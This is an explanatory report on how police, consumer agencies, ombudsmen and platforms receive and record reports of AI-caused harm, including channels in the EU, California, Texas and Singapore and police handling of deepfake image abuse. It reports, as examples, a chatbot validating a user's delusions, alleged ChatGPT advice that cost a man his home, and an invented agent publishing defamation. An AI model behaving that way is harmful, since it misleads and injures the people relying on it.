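# How Police, Consumer Agencies, Ombudsmen and Platforms Handle Reports of Harm Caused by AI

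## What an AI harm report is and what happens to one

An AI harm report is an account of harm in which an AI system played a part. It usually comes from the person harmed, but sometimes from a relative or a lawyer. People take these reports to the police, consumer protection agencies, ombudsmen (independent bodies that examine complaints against public offices or firms), and the companies that run the AI systems or the platforms where the harm appeared. Police forces, consumer agencies and ombudsmen existed before AI, and they mostly sort reports into older categories such as fraud, harassment or maladministration. What happens to a report depends a good deal on whether it fits one of those categories.

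*Intake* here means receiving and recording reports, from the first contact until someone opens or closes a case. A *channel* is any form, phone line, desk or address a person can use to report harm.

### Three kinds of harm

It helps to sort reports by what did the damage. The examples here are invented.

- Harm by a system's output: a man who suspects his neighbours of poisoning him talks it over with a chatbot every night. The chatbot agrees with him and suggests how they might be doing it. He stops eating and ends up in hospital, and his sister files a report.
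- Harm by a system's decision: software at a benefits office matches a woman's file to a stranger's earnings, and her payments stop.
- Harm by a person using AI: a schoolboy feeds a classmate's holiday photo into an app, gets back a nude picture of her and passes it round. This is intimate image abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones.

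The evidence is in a different place in each case. The man's chat log is on his phone and on the company's servers. The record of the benefits decision is held by the benefits office, and the woman may see only a letter that doesn't mention software. The girl can see the picture but probably doesn't know which app made it.

Someone still has to decide whether AI "played a part" in the harm. The AI Incident Database is a public archive of AI harms, and its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors, as a rough test, to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the main cause. A scam that uses a deepfake qualifies even if the tool that made the deepfake worked as designed. A leak of staff data from an AI company through poor access controls does not qualify,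 because no AI component caused it.

An intake clerk can use that test without knowing anything about models, but it won't settle every case. Nobody at a front desk can tell whether the man would have stopped eating anyway. The sensible course is to add an *AI flag* to the record, a field for noting that an AI system was or may have been involved, and leave the question of cause to an investigator.

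### The four receivers

Police can investigate, seize phones and arrest people, but only when they suspect an offence. The faked nude is a crime in many countries, but a chatbot's agreeable answers and a clerical error at a benefits office usually are not. Police also receive very large numbers of reports. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, its intake for online crime, receives an average of almost 3,000 complaints a day, or about a million a year, according to the *2025 IC3 Report* (2026).

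Consumer protection agencies can sue firms and win money back for customers, often on behalf of the public rather than the person who complained. The main one in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) says that the agency received 6.5 million consumer reports in 2024 and does not intervene in individual disputes. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, reports 40 actions against fraud and similar practices in fiscal year 2025, with over $1.8 billion in redress across all the agency's work. Consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025. A report has almost no chance of leading to a lawsuit by itself, but it can add to thousands of others about the same firm.

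An ombudsman is the obvious place for the woman whose benefits stopped to complain. Ombudsmen can typically ask for the benefits office's files, find out how it reached the decision and press it to put things right. They usually wait until the office has had a chance to answer the complaint. They don't prosecute, many can only recommend a remedy, and a chatbot company is often outside their remit.

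Trust-and-safety teams are the staff of a platform or AI company who handle reports of abuse and dangerous use. They can act fastest, by deleting the picture, suspending the account, reading the conversation log or telling the engineers. But they can act only on their own service, and their employer may be the party at fault. User reports matter to them even though companies run automated monitors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents. The figure is only suggestive because it covers production incidents, not specifically injuries to users, but monitors seem even less likely to detect harm to a user, such as a man who has stopped eating.

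### From receipt to aggregation

A report passes through up to seven steps. The FTC's process is a useful example because much of it is public.

*Receipt* is when the person finds a channel and submits their account. According to a US Department of Justice guide (2026), people using the FTC's fraud form can file anonymously but cannot save a half-finished form or attach documents. They therefore cannot submit a recording of a cloned voice with the form, and they can include only the parts of a chat log that they retype.

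*Recording* turns the account into an entry with fixed fields. Details that don't have their own field are kept only if the form has space for free text. *Classification* assigns the report to a category. On the FTC's form, the reporter clicks the box that fits best, and the agency later sorts all reports into 29 top categories. A man who wired money after hearing his daughter's cloned voice would reasonably click "An Impersonator", which is correct but doesn't record that AI was involved.

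*Triage* means deciding what a report is about (*classification*), how urgent it is (*priority*) and who should deal with it (*referral*). Priority determines how soon someone reads the report. There is no common standard for AI cases, so one body may rush a report that another leaves in a queue. Sidhu and colleagues list standardising triage among the field's open problems. Referral passes the report to a body with the power to act on it. The FTC does this in bulk by letting more than 2,000 US law enforcers search its database. The database also includes complaints from econsumer.gov, a site for reporting cross-border scams. Certified agencies in many other countries have access too, according to the site's page *How We Use and Share Your Data*.

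*Closure* ends the file, with or without a remedy. The FTC gives people who report losing money to a scam advice on how to try to recover it, but doesn't phone them to discuss the report. The last stage is *aggregation*, in which analysts count reports together and look for a *signal*, a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation but not to prove a cause. The FTC says many of its fraud cases start from or draw on its database of reports, even though those reports are unverified.

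Three things can go wrong along this route, and they do not all go wrong in the same place.

A *missing channel* means that a report has nowhere to go. This can happen at receipt, when no organisation will take the report, or at referral, when the organisation that took it can find nobody with the power to act. The sister of the man in hospital could easily face both problems. The police might see no offence, the ombudsman might have no authority over the company, and a consumer agency might take her report but know of no regulator to send it to.

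*Dismissal* means closing or turning away a report without examining the harm it describes. It can happen at receipt, when a desk officer sends the schoolgirl home because "it isn't really you in the picture". It can also happen at the priority step, when a report is ranked so low that it reaches a time limit and is closed before anyone examines it, and at closure, when someone gets a template reply though nobody has read their report. The FTC is a borderline case because it stores reports for five years and may base a lawsuit on a thousand of them, but doesn't promise to examine any individual report.

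*Misclassification* means recording a report in a category that hides the harm or the part AI played in it. It arises at recording, if the form has no AI flag, and at classification, if the closest available category is wrong. The damage appears only at aggregation, when reports are counted together. If one faulty matching program stops payments to a hundred people, their reports can be filed as a hundred "late payments", which looks like slow administration. Each person might still get the money back without the overseer learning about the fault. Misclassification is therefore harder to notice than dismissal, which leaves complainants with a reason to object.

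### How few cases reach a public database

Much of what researchers and policymakers know about AI harm comes from public databases, but most cases never reach one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route as a funnel with six filters in sequence, and the case of the woman at the benefits office would have to pass through all of them.

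1. Detection: the harm happens and someone can notice it. She notices at once, because the money is missing.
2. Attribution: someone recognises that AI was behind it. Her letter refers to "a change in your circumstances", so this is where her case most likely ends.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it publicly, such as a journalist or a lawyer.
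5. Capture: the database picks that report up.
6. Scope: the case fits the database's definition of an incident.

If half the cases get through each filter, then of 1,000 harms, 500 would pass detection, 250 attribution, 125 recording, about 63 disclosure, 31 capture and 16 scope. The database would miss more than 98% of cases, even though each filter removes only half of those that reach it.

Because the losses multiply, small advantages grow large. Take another kind of harm, equally common, of which 90% gets through each filter. About 531 of its 1,000 cases arrive. A reader of the database would see some 34 cases of that harm for every one of the other and conclude, wrongly, that it was 34 times as frequent. A rise over time can mislead in the same way. If journalists get more interested and disclosure goes from 50% to 75%, the 16 becomes 23 with no change in harm at all. (Exposure, meaning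 how many people, uses or decisions could have led to the harm, distorts raw counts too, and needs a method of its own.)

Real pass rates are mostly unknown, but there is one firm figure for ordinary fraud. The FTC cites a 2021 paper by K. B. Anderson in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes complaints about firms. If 4.8% replaces one of the 50% rates above, 1.5 cases in 1,000 arrive.

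According to Mengesha and colleagues, harms are most likely to get through when they are sudden, dramatic and plainly AI-related, and when the victims are vocal, speak English and have financial backing. Examples include a fatal crash of a self-driving car and a chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral. They give bias cases that people pursue through the courts a middling chance. Slow, scattered harms to people without resources mostly never get through. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever having identified the pattern.

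By that measure, harm from a system's decision fares worst, because the victim often cannot see the system. Harm from a system's output does better only when it ends in a death or a lawsuit. In the same paper, the researchers searched the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories. Using OpenAI's published usage figures, they estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations that year. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the estimate applies one company's rates to the whole market and counts bad replies, while the monitor mostly records injuries and lawsuits. Even so, the estimate is about a million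 times the number of cases found, so a great many injuries may never have been written up.

A person can report an AI harm to the right agency and have it properly recorded, but the report may still not enter the public record unless a journalist or a court takes it up. Only law enforcement can read the FTC's database, for example. Public databases rely heavily on the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses only news outlets as sources, and a process for open submissions is still in development. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, want a framework that lets anyone report. The AI Incident Database does accept submissions from the public, but these are also mostly news articles, and 123 named contributors account for 84% of them.

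### What counts as an AI incident

The last filter, scope, depends on how an AI incident is defined, and the two best-known databases use different definitions. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health (including mental health), the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, so all three kinds of harm qualify.

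The paper defines an *AI hazard* as an event that could plausibly have led to such harm but did not, and explicitly includes near misses. The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, defining an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system is implicated. An earlier classification in the database marked 15 incidents as near misses, 41 as harm caused and 44 as unclear.

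Atherton and McGregor count an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. An event stopped by a safeguard that worked as designed does not count. The table lists some of their examples beside the OECD's wording. The last two OECD entries are inferences from that wording.

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| A victim sends money after a call from a cloned voice | Incident | Incident |
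| The victim is about to send it, and a bank employee steps in | Hazard | Incident |
| A robot moves dangerously, detects the fault and shuts itself down | Probably a hazard | Usually not an incident |
| Researchers show that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack | Probably a hazard | Issue (a harm yet to occur) |

The word "alleged" also matters, because the database's editors record public allegations without ruling on them. An intake clerk is in a similar position, with only the reporter's account to go on.

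In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm or, in broader definitions, nearly did. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include near misses in their working definition and note that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The EU's AI Act, which requires companies to report serious incidents, counts only events that caused actual harm, as does the OECD.

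Intake staff do not have to choose between the two definitions. If they keep near misses and label them, an analyst can later count reports with or without them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. At present, the woman who hangs up on a cloned voice has lost nothing, so busy staff have good reason to send her away, even though she may be able to give them the number the call came from.

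## Where a harmed person can report

Until recently, people harmed by AI could report it only to bodies set up for other purposes. The European Union, California and Texas have since opened channels for complaints about AI, mainly for harm caused by a system's own output or decision. Singapore has opened one for online harm, which is usually caused by a person, sometimes using AI. Of the four, only Singapore's channel exists mainly to help the person who reports the harm.

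| Channel | Who may report | What it accepts | Duty to answer | Help for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act complaint | Any person or organisation, by name | Breaches of the Act | The EU's AI Office says if a complaint is outside its remit | None promised |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Any member of the public | "Critical safety incidents" | None | None |
| Texas attorney general | Any person | Complaints about AI systems | An explanation, on request | Not routinely |
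| Singapore Online Safety Commission | Victims | Five online harms | No stated deadline | Takedowns and limits on accounts |

### The European Union

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products on sale obey the law. Complainants must have grounds to think that someone breached the Act. They need not have been harmed, and even serious harm is not enough without such grounds. Under the amended text, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, authorities must take complaints "into account" in their surveillance work. They don't owe complainants a remedy, but complainants can still go to court.

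The Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, but a July amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* gives these as the latest start dates in the original proposal, and lawmakers made them fixed. People can already complain, but until those duties start they can mostly allege only breaches of the Act's bans and transparency rules.

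According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment extends those bans to AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The schoolgirl whose classmate made a fake nude could now complain about the app. Her complaint might get the app taken off the market, but it wouldn't delete copies of the picture already on people's phones.

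A harmed person would first have to find the right office, which can depend on whose model an app runs on, and few users know that. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems that run on a general-purpose model made by the same company as the system, and systems inside very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle the rest through their own mechanisms, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A complaint about ChatGPT therefore goes to the AI Office, but a complaint about a start-up's legal-advice app that runs on the same OpenAI model goes to a national authority.

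The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes an online form for complaints to the AI Office. Complainants give their name, contact details, the country and a detailed account, in any official EU language. They get a reference number, and the office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. It may pass the complaint to a national authority if they consent. The office does not commit to a date for any of these steps.

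Whistleblowers inside AI companies get better terms. They can report anonymously, and eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lists deadlines for the office's replies: seven working days to confirm receipt, fourteen to say whether it can handle the case, and normally three months for feedback.

Individuals also can't use the complaints tool to allege that a general-purpose model itself breaks the rules, for instance because its maker never assessed the model's risks. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open only to companies that build products on such a model.

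### California and Texas

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) required the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to open a reporting channel for AI developers and the public. The portal is live and confidential, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But it accepts only critical safety incidents involving frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single event. One injury can be enough if it results from a loss of control of the model, or from tampering with or theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some deception by a model against its own developer also counts, though members of the public are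 unlikely to witness it.

People who report an event must explain why it qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use of the model, which an outsider can seldom know. The office "shall" review developers' reports but "may" review the public's, so it could lawfully leave every public report unread. A narrow remit makes sense for a service meant for catastrophes, but critics told CalMatters (2025) that the law leaves out discrimination and government systems that score people. The portal would not help the woman whose benefits stopped.

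Texas has a much wider formal remit. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* requires the attorney general to run a web page for complaints about AI systems, including alleged harm to a person's "financial livelihood". The attorney general must review the complaints and share them with the state's information technology department. Complainants can ask that department for an explanation. The legislature must receive a summary of the complaints and their outcomes every two years, the first by 30 November 2026. But the law's enforcement powers apply only to government bodies and their suppliers.

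The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers private companies. After a single complaint, the attorney general may demand details of a system's data, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. But most of the prohibitions depend on intent. A company breaks the rule on self-harm only if it builds or deploys a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, so carelessness probably doesn't violate it. The company also gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, and the person who complained can't sue under this law.

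The Texas Attorney General takes AI complaints on its privacy form, according to *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint*. Its general form is for deceptive business practices, scams and billing problems. Someone who lost money by following a chatbot's advice would naturally choose the general form, so a count of AI complaints based on the privacy form would miss the case. People can attach recordings and documents, an advantage over the FTC's fraud form, but their complaints are open to the public and the office may never contact them again. According to an older page, *File consumer complaint*, the office cannot routinely resolve individual complaints.

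On 23 October 2026, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued OpenAI, partly over harmful advice from ChatGPT. The suit alleges breaches of consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, so an older law can apply to conduct that the AI law may not cover. It is unclear whether complaints prompted the suit. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, is funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate.

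### Singapore

Singapore's Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026 under a 2025 law, according to AsiaOne's *Victims of online harms can turn to Online Safety Commission for help* (2026). It began by taking reports of five harms: intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, doxxing (publishing someone's private details), online harassment and online stalking. It can order platforms, forum administrators and the people who posted the material to take it down, and can penalise them if they don't. Victims of harassment or stalking must first report to the platform and wait 24 hours, but victims of the other three harms can go straight to the commission. In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the FTC's Take It Down portal, which covers only intimate images.

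The commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months, mostly about doxxing and harassment. More than 90% of the reports it referred to platforms have been resolved (Sardar, 2026, *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months*). That is a good start, but the percentage leaves out reports the commission didn't refer, and "resolved" may not mean that the material came down. The law minister, Edwin Tong, wants to judge success by whether cases fall over time because the commission has learned to prevent repeats (AsiaOne, 2026, *'It's not a numbers thing'*).

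AsiaOne's *Online Safety Commission offers hope, but victims want process simplified* (2026) shows why people wanted such a body. Renae Cheng, a content creator, had been dealing for two years with AI-generated videos that showed a stranger groping her. She reported them to TikTok several times, but TikTok told her they didn't breach its guidelines. She planned to take the case to the commission.

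Other victims in the same article were relieved that the commission existed but found the paperwork daunting. The commission has separate forms for removing material, seeking compensation and identifying an anonymous perpetrator. The police and each platform have their own forms too. To use every route, someone with images on ten platforms would fill in about 14 forms, telling much the same story and attaching the same evidence each time. "How many times do I need to be retraumatised?" asked a woman who had been threatened with AI-made sexual images. Victims also wanted an estimated response time, because copies spread while they wait. These views come from a few interviews in the commission's first week, though readers can check the number of forms themselves.

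### Three cases, from door to door

The cases below come from Texas, the UK and Denmark. All three concern harm caused by a system's output or decision, which is the kind of harm the new channels ought to be most useful for.

Klaus Elmfelt Aerenlund, a Dane, is suing OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Tech Times UK's *60-Year-Old Man Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Cost Him His Home* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT told him he could stop paying rent and stay in his flat. He says it assured him, "You will not end up on the street," and drafted the letter to his landlord. He withheld three months' rent, lost the flat in June 2026 and slept outdoors for weeks. No court has tested these claims yet.

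Suppose he had looked for a complaints office before a lawyer. A Danish rent tribunal can hear some disputes with a landlord but has no power over a chatbot. The Danish Consumer Ombudsman enforces marketing law on behalf of consumers generally and doesn't settle individual disputes. The EU's AI Office would be the right place to complain under the AI Act, since OpenAI makes both the model and the product. But wrong advice alone doesn't breach the Act, so he would have to argue that the system used purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, which the Act bans when they cause significant harm. His chat log might help, because the chatbot allegedly told him when he began to have doubts that he was not delusional, "just ahead of the curve".

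In England, the Legal Ombudsman takes complaints about regulated lawyers, which excludes chatbots. Citizens Advice, a charity that runs the national consumer helpline, can pass a report to local trading standards officers. They may use it against the company but won't recover the harmed person's losses.

Texas has a committee on the unauthorised practice of law, but state law exempts software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer. The remaining option is to complain to the attorney general, who might add the complaint to the evidence against OpenAI.

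Somebody can take his report in all three places, but no complaints body clearly has the power to decide whether the chatbot's advice was at fault and order compensation for the lost home. He needs to go to court for that, as he did.

**Defamation by an AI agent.** In this invented case, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, is researching building firms and publishes a post falsely accusing a builder of fraud. Nothing on the page identifies the agent's owner.

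The police will probably turn away someone who reports defamation. It is normally a civil matter in Texas and England, and in Denmark, where it is still an offence, victims generally have to bring the case themselves. Neither the AI Act nor the Texas AI laws have a rule against defamation.

The website that hosts the post is a better place to report it. EU law requires hosts to accept notices about illegal content and tell the sender their decision. In England, a website can lose a legal defence if it ignores a notice from a harmed person who can't identify the author. In the United States, hosts are generally immune from liability for what others post, so the harmed person depends on the site's willingness to act.

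She can also complain to the data protection authorities in Denmark and the UK that the post contains false personal data. The Danish authority has to handle such a complaint, and she can go to court if it tells her nothing for three months, which is a stronger right than any in Article 85. But the authority needs somebody to hold responsible, and no agency in any of the three places has the job of tracing an agent's owner for her, so she would need a court order. Singapore does have a form for identifying an anonymous perpetrator, but it covers only the harms on its list, so she would have to show that the post was harassment.

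**A rejected tenant.** In this case, also invented, a letting agent's software gives an applicant a low score, and she loses the flat. She has more places to report the harm than the people in the other two cases.

If a Texas rental applicant's score came from a screening company's report, federal law entitles her to a notice naming the company, a free copy of the report, and a way to dispute errors. If she suspects discrimination, she can report it to the Texas Workforce Commission, which investigates housing complaints. The state's AI law adds little because it requires proof of intent, and a discriminatory effect alone is not enough to prove it.

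In England, the letting agent must belong to a redress scheme, which can look at how the agent treated her. The data protection regulator can look at how the agent used her data. A discrimination claim goes to court. In Denmark, the Board of Equal Treatment decides discrimination complaints for free and can award compensation.

The AI Act may eventually help her too. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The Act's list of these systems doesn't name tenant screening, but it includes credit scoring, which might cover her score. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, so she probably can't use the right before then.

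Suppose that her data are accurate and no discrimination is involved, but the software gives lower scores to people who have moved house often. Data protection law in Denmark and the UK may let her demand that a person review the decision, if software alone made it. If a letting agent glanced at the score and clicked "reject", she may not have even that right, and no body in any of the three places clearly has the remit to ask whether the score was any good.

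### One door or many

Specialised bodies have an advantage over a general AI complaints desk. Singapore's commission can order a takedown because the law defines the harms it handles and gives it powers to match. A general desk would lack such powers and would add a step before the report reached a body that had them.

Specialised reporting channels require harmed people to work out where their reports belong. In the EU, they have to know who made the model. In California, they have to know whether the model passed a computing threshold, and in Texas they have to guess that bad advice belongs under privacy. Trained staff could settle most of these questions in minutes, so it seems better to have one shared form and keep the specialised offices to handle the reports it collects. One of the Singaporean victims proposed something similar, in which a person would submit their account once and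 then tick the routes it should take. Platforms would still need to accept the shared form. An error at a single intake office would affect everyone, so its staff need to be good and other ways to report should stay open.

A shared form doesn't help if the office that receives it turns people away. Telling people to try elsewhere takes little effort and lets them decide who sees their story, but some will give up, and the office that turned them away won't find out. Danish administrative law instead requires a public authority that receives a written inquiry outside its remit to forward it to the right authority, as far as possible. The AI Office is allowed to forward reports but doesn't have to, and it can do so only with consent.

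Consent to share a report matters because a confidential one could end up with an office like the Texas attorney general's, where members of the public can ask to see complaints. The form can ask for consent at the start and name the likely recipients. The first office should then keep the file open until another accepts it, because otherwise each may believe the other has it. Some reports, like the builder's request to trace an owner, will have no recipient. Staff should record these as "no body has the remit" and count them so that lawmakers can see where the gap is.

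Relatives and bystanders should be able to use the same form, because a victim may have died or may still believe what the chatbot said, for example about a poisoning plot. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that detecting some harms, especially diffuse ones that no company can detect, depends entirely on reports from those affected. When those people can't report, someone near them has to. The EU accepts complaints from anyone with grounds, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists public interest organisations among those who can use the AI Office's tool. A charity that has seen twenty similar cases may notice a pattern that no single victim could see.

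An office that handles reports can accept a sister's report of harm to her brother, even though she may have the facts wrong or may hand over a chat log that he wanted to keep private. It can take her account without the log and use it to look for patterns. It needs his permission, or proof that she can act for him, only when it seeks a remedy in his name or asks the company for his data.

Anonymous reports are harder to check and easier to fake, and staff usually can't ask a follow-up question. Staff also can't get a picture removed or money refunded for someone they can't identify. But requiring a name is a heavy burden on someone whose evidence is a sexual image or months of private conversation. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* already partly solves this problem with a secure inbox through which AI Office staff can question people who remain anonymous. The tool is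 for AI companies' employees, but there is no obvious technical reason not to offer the same inbox to people harmed by those companies' products.

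## How police record and investigate AI-caused harm

Police mostly deal with harm caused by people using AI, because they need an offence and a suspect. When someone reports AI-made sexual images, for example, the report usually comes from the victim or a relative, and an officer decides whether it describes a crime. If it does, the force records an offence, and investigators secure evidence and try to identify a suspect. The case then ends with or without a charge.

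### Most victims don't go to the police

In a survey led by Nicola Henry of RMIT University, about 7% of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States said they had experienced AI-generated image abuse since turning 18. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) says the survey counted making or altering intimate images with AI, sharing them, and threatening to release them. Almost 87% of victims said the abuse had affected their health, relationships, work or finances. More men than women said they had experienced it (10.2% against 3.8%), but women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety.

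Police record very little AI image abuse. In 2026 Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, sent freedom of information requests to all 43 police forces in England and Wales. Jones's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates* reports 21,905 offences between July 2021 and February 2026 in the 25 forces whose data on outcomes Refuge could use. If the survey's 7% holds for the roughly 48 million adults in England and Wales, AI image abuse alone has affected more than 3 million people there. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the survey covers all of adult life and the police data cover less than five years in just over half the forces. But the police count is small even though it includes every kind of intimate image abuse, such as leaked photos in which AI played no part.

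The police data also differ from the survey. Where forces knew the victim's gender, 76% of victims were women. Men may rarely report AI-made images, or such images may be a small part of what police record. Refuge's figures do not separate AI-made images from the rest, so they cannot confirm either explanation.

Only 4% of people who reported their abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, also reported it to the police, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council statement *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025). Helpline users aren't typical victims. They are readier than most to ask for help, but some probably chose the helpline because they didn't want to involve the police. As a rough illustration, if 4% of a thousand victims went to the police and forces brought charges in 4.8% of those cases, the rate Refuge found, 40 would report the abuse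 and about two would see a charge.

Some victims may not know that a crime has taken place. The police commissioned the consultancy Crest Advisory to survey 1,700 people in England and Wales about sexual deepfakes, and only 14% were aware of the current law. Science and Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* reports that 92% thought sexual deepfakes were harmful, though many thought phone theft did more damage. The widely quoted finding that one in four people see nothing wrong with sexual deepfakes, or feel neutral about them, combines two different answers. When asked about someone who makes an intimate deepfake of a partner and shares it after an argument, 13% said this should be legally and morally acceptable and another 9% were neutral. The survey didn't test police officers separately.

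Other victims expect the police to blame them. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) quotes an interviewee who said officers ask, "Why did you share your photos on social media in the first place?" Many women in that study thought it was safer to stay silent. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Schools do little to help victims of deepfake sex crimes* describes a family who reported deepfake abuse at a South Korean school and then had to prove it themselves.

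A victim who is willing to report still has to describe the image to a stranger. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) cites an experiment in which volunteers pretending to report non-consensual pornography online froze in front of the empty text box. A real victim would presumably find it harder, so an officer who asks questions and writes down the answers will probably get a fuller account than one who hands over a blank form.

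### Deciding whether it is a crime

The law on sexual images in England and Wales has changed several times in about a decade. A 2015 act made it an offence to disclose private sexual photographs without consent and with intent to cause distress, and Parliament added threats to share them in 2021. The Online Safety Act 2023 removed the need to prove such intent for the basic sharing offence and explicitly covers digitally altered images. Since early 2026, it has also been an offence to create a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent, or to ask another person to create one, even if nobody shares it.

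An officer who last had training in 2020 would therefore get several of today's cases wrong. Some women have told Refuge's support team that when they reported an abuser's threat to share images, officers told them to come back once the images were out. That advice has been wrong since 2021. These accounts come from women who sought Refuge's help, so they can't show how common the mistake is. A supervisor can easily check for it by reading a sample of closed reports.

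Officers also have to decide what new offences cover. In a South Korean case that Financial News (2026) describes, police took less than three weeks to find "no suspicion of a crime" in sexualised deepfakes of a woman. They reasoned that the exposure was not excessive and that the images showed no sexual act. They did see possible defamation, but prosecutors sent that part back for more investigation. The police applied a narrow reading of what counts as sexual, but this wasn't a dismissal in the sense used here, because they had examined the images. The woman said she remained constantly afraid of meeting the man again.

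### What forces can't search for

Once an officer decides that a report describes a crime, the force files it under an offence code. The code for sharing an intimate image is the same whether the image was taken with a camera or generated by an AI app, so any mention of AI has to go in the record's free-text field.

Dorset Police's *Freedom of Information (FOI) Act request* (2024) concerned deepfake reports from August 2023 to August 2024. Staff searched records filed under two offence codes for logs containing the word "deepfake" and found none. The search would have missed any log in which an officer wrote "AI nude" or "fake photo" instead, and any case filed as harassment.

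North Yorkshire Police received a request for two years of incidents containing "deepfake" together with "porn" or "pornography". The force searched its crime records for the phrases "fake porn" and "deepfake porn" and found no matches. According to Refuge's data, the same force recorded 474 intimate image offences between July 2021 and February 2026. It would be surprising if none of these involved a fake, but finding out would require reading the files. The force also warned against comparing its answer with those of other forces, because their systems and recording procedures differ.

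Before 31 January 2024, police forces had no formal duty to record threats to share intimate images as a separate offence. In the eleven forces that gave Refuge figures on these threats, recorded cases rose by 344% between the year to June 2022 and the year to June 2025. Some of that may be a real increase, but Refuge says part of it is probably due to better recording. An AI flag on crime records would likely produce a similar rise in its first years, and forces can expect headlines about it.

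South Korean police count deepfakes separately. In a 2025 crackdown, they detected 1,553 deepfake cases, which made up 35.2% of detected cybersex crimes and were the largest category, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). British police would have to commission a manual review to get an equivalent figure.

The AI flag needs more options than yes and no. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes that when clearing houses receive reports of child abuse images and pass them on to police, the reports don't always have an AI label. One reason is that staff understandably fear marking a photo as AI-made when it shows a real child in danger. But missing labels make it harder for police to decide which cases to read first. The options "confirmed", "suspected" and "not known" would let an officer record a suspicion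 without lowering a case's priority.

### From an image to a suspect

AI makes suspects harder to find, but it can leave more evidence on their devices. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compares what an investigator could find in several invented cases with and without AI. Its argument rests on reasoning about these cases rather than on police files.

If a man secretly films himself having sex with his girlfriend and posts the video after she leaves him, she knows at once who made it. The video shows the flat they shared and perhaps his tattoos, and the file may contain data about when and where he recorded it. If he instead uses AI to make a sexual video from her holiday photos, nothing in the video points to him, and anyone who could see those photos could have made it. Investigators have only the upload time and the platform's records of the account.

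If police have a suspect and can search his phone, they may find the app that made the image, the source photos, a copy of the result and a saved login for the account that posted it. The AI service may hold his uploads, prompts and IP address, and there may also be payment records. But investigators can't ask for these records until they know which service he used, and they often learn that only from his device.

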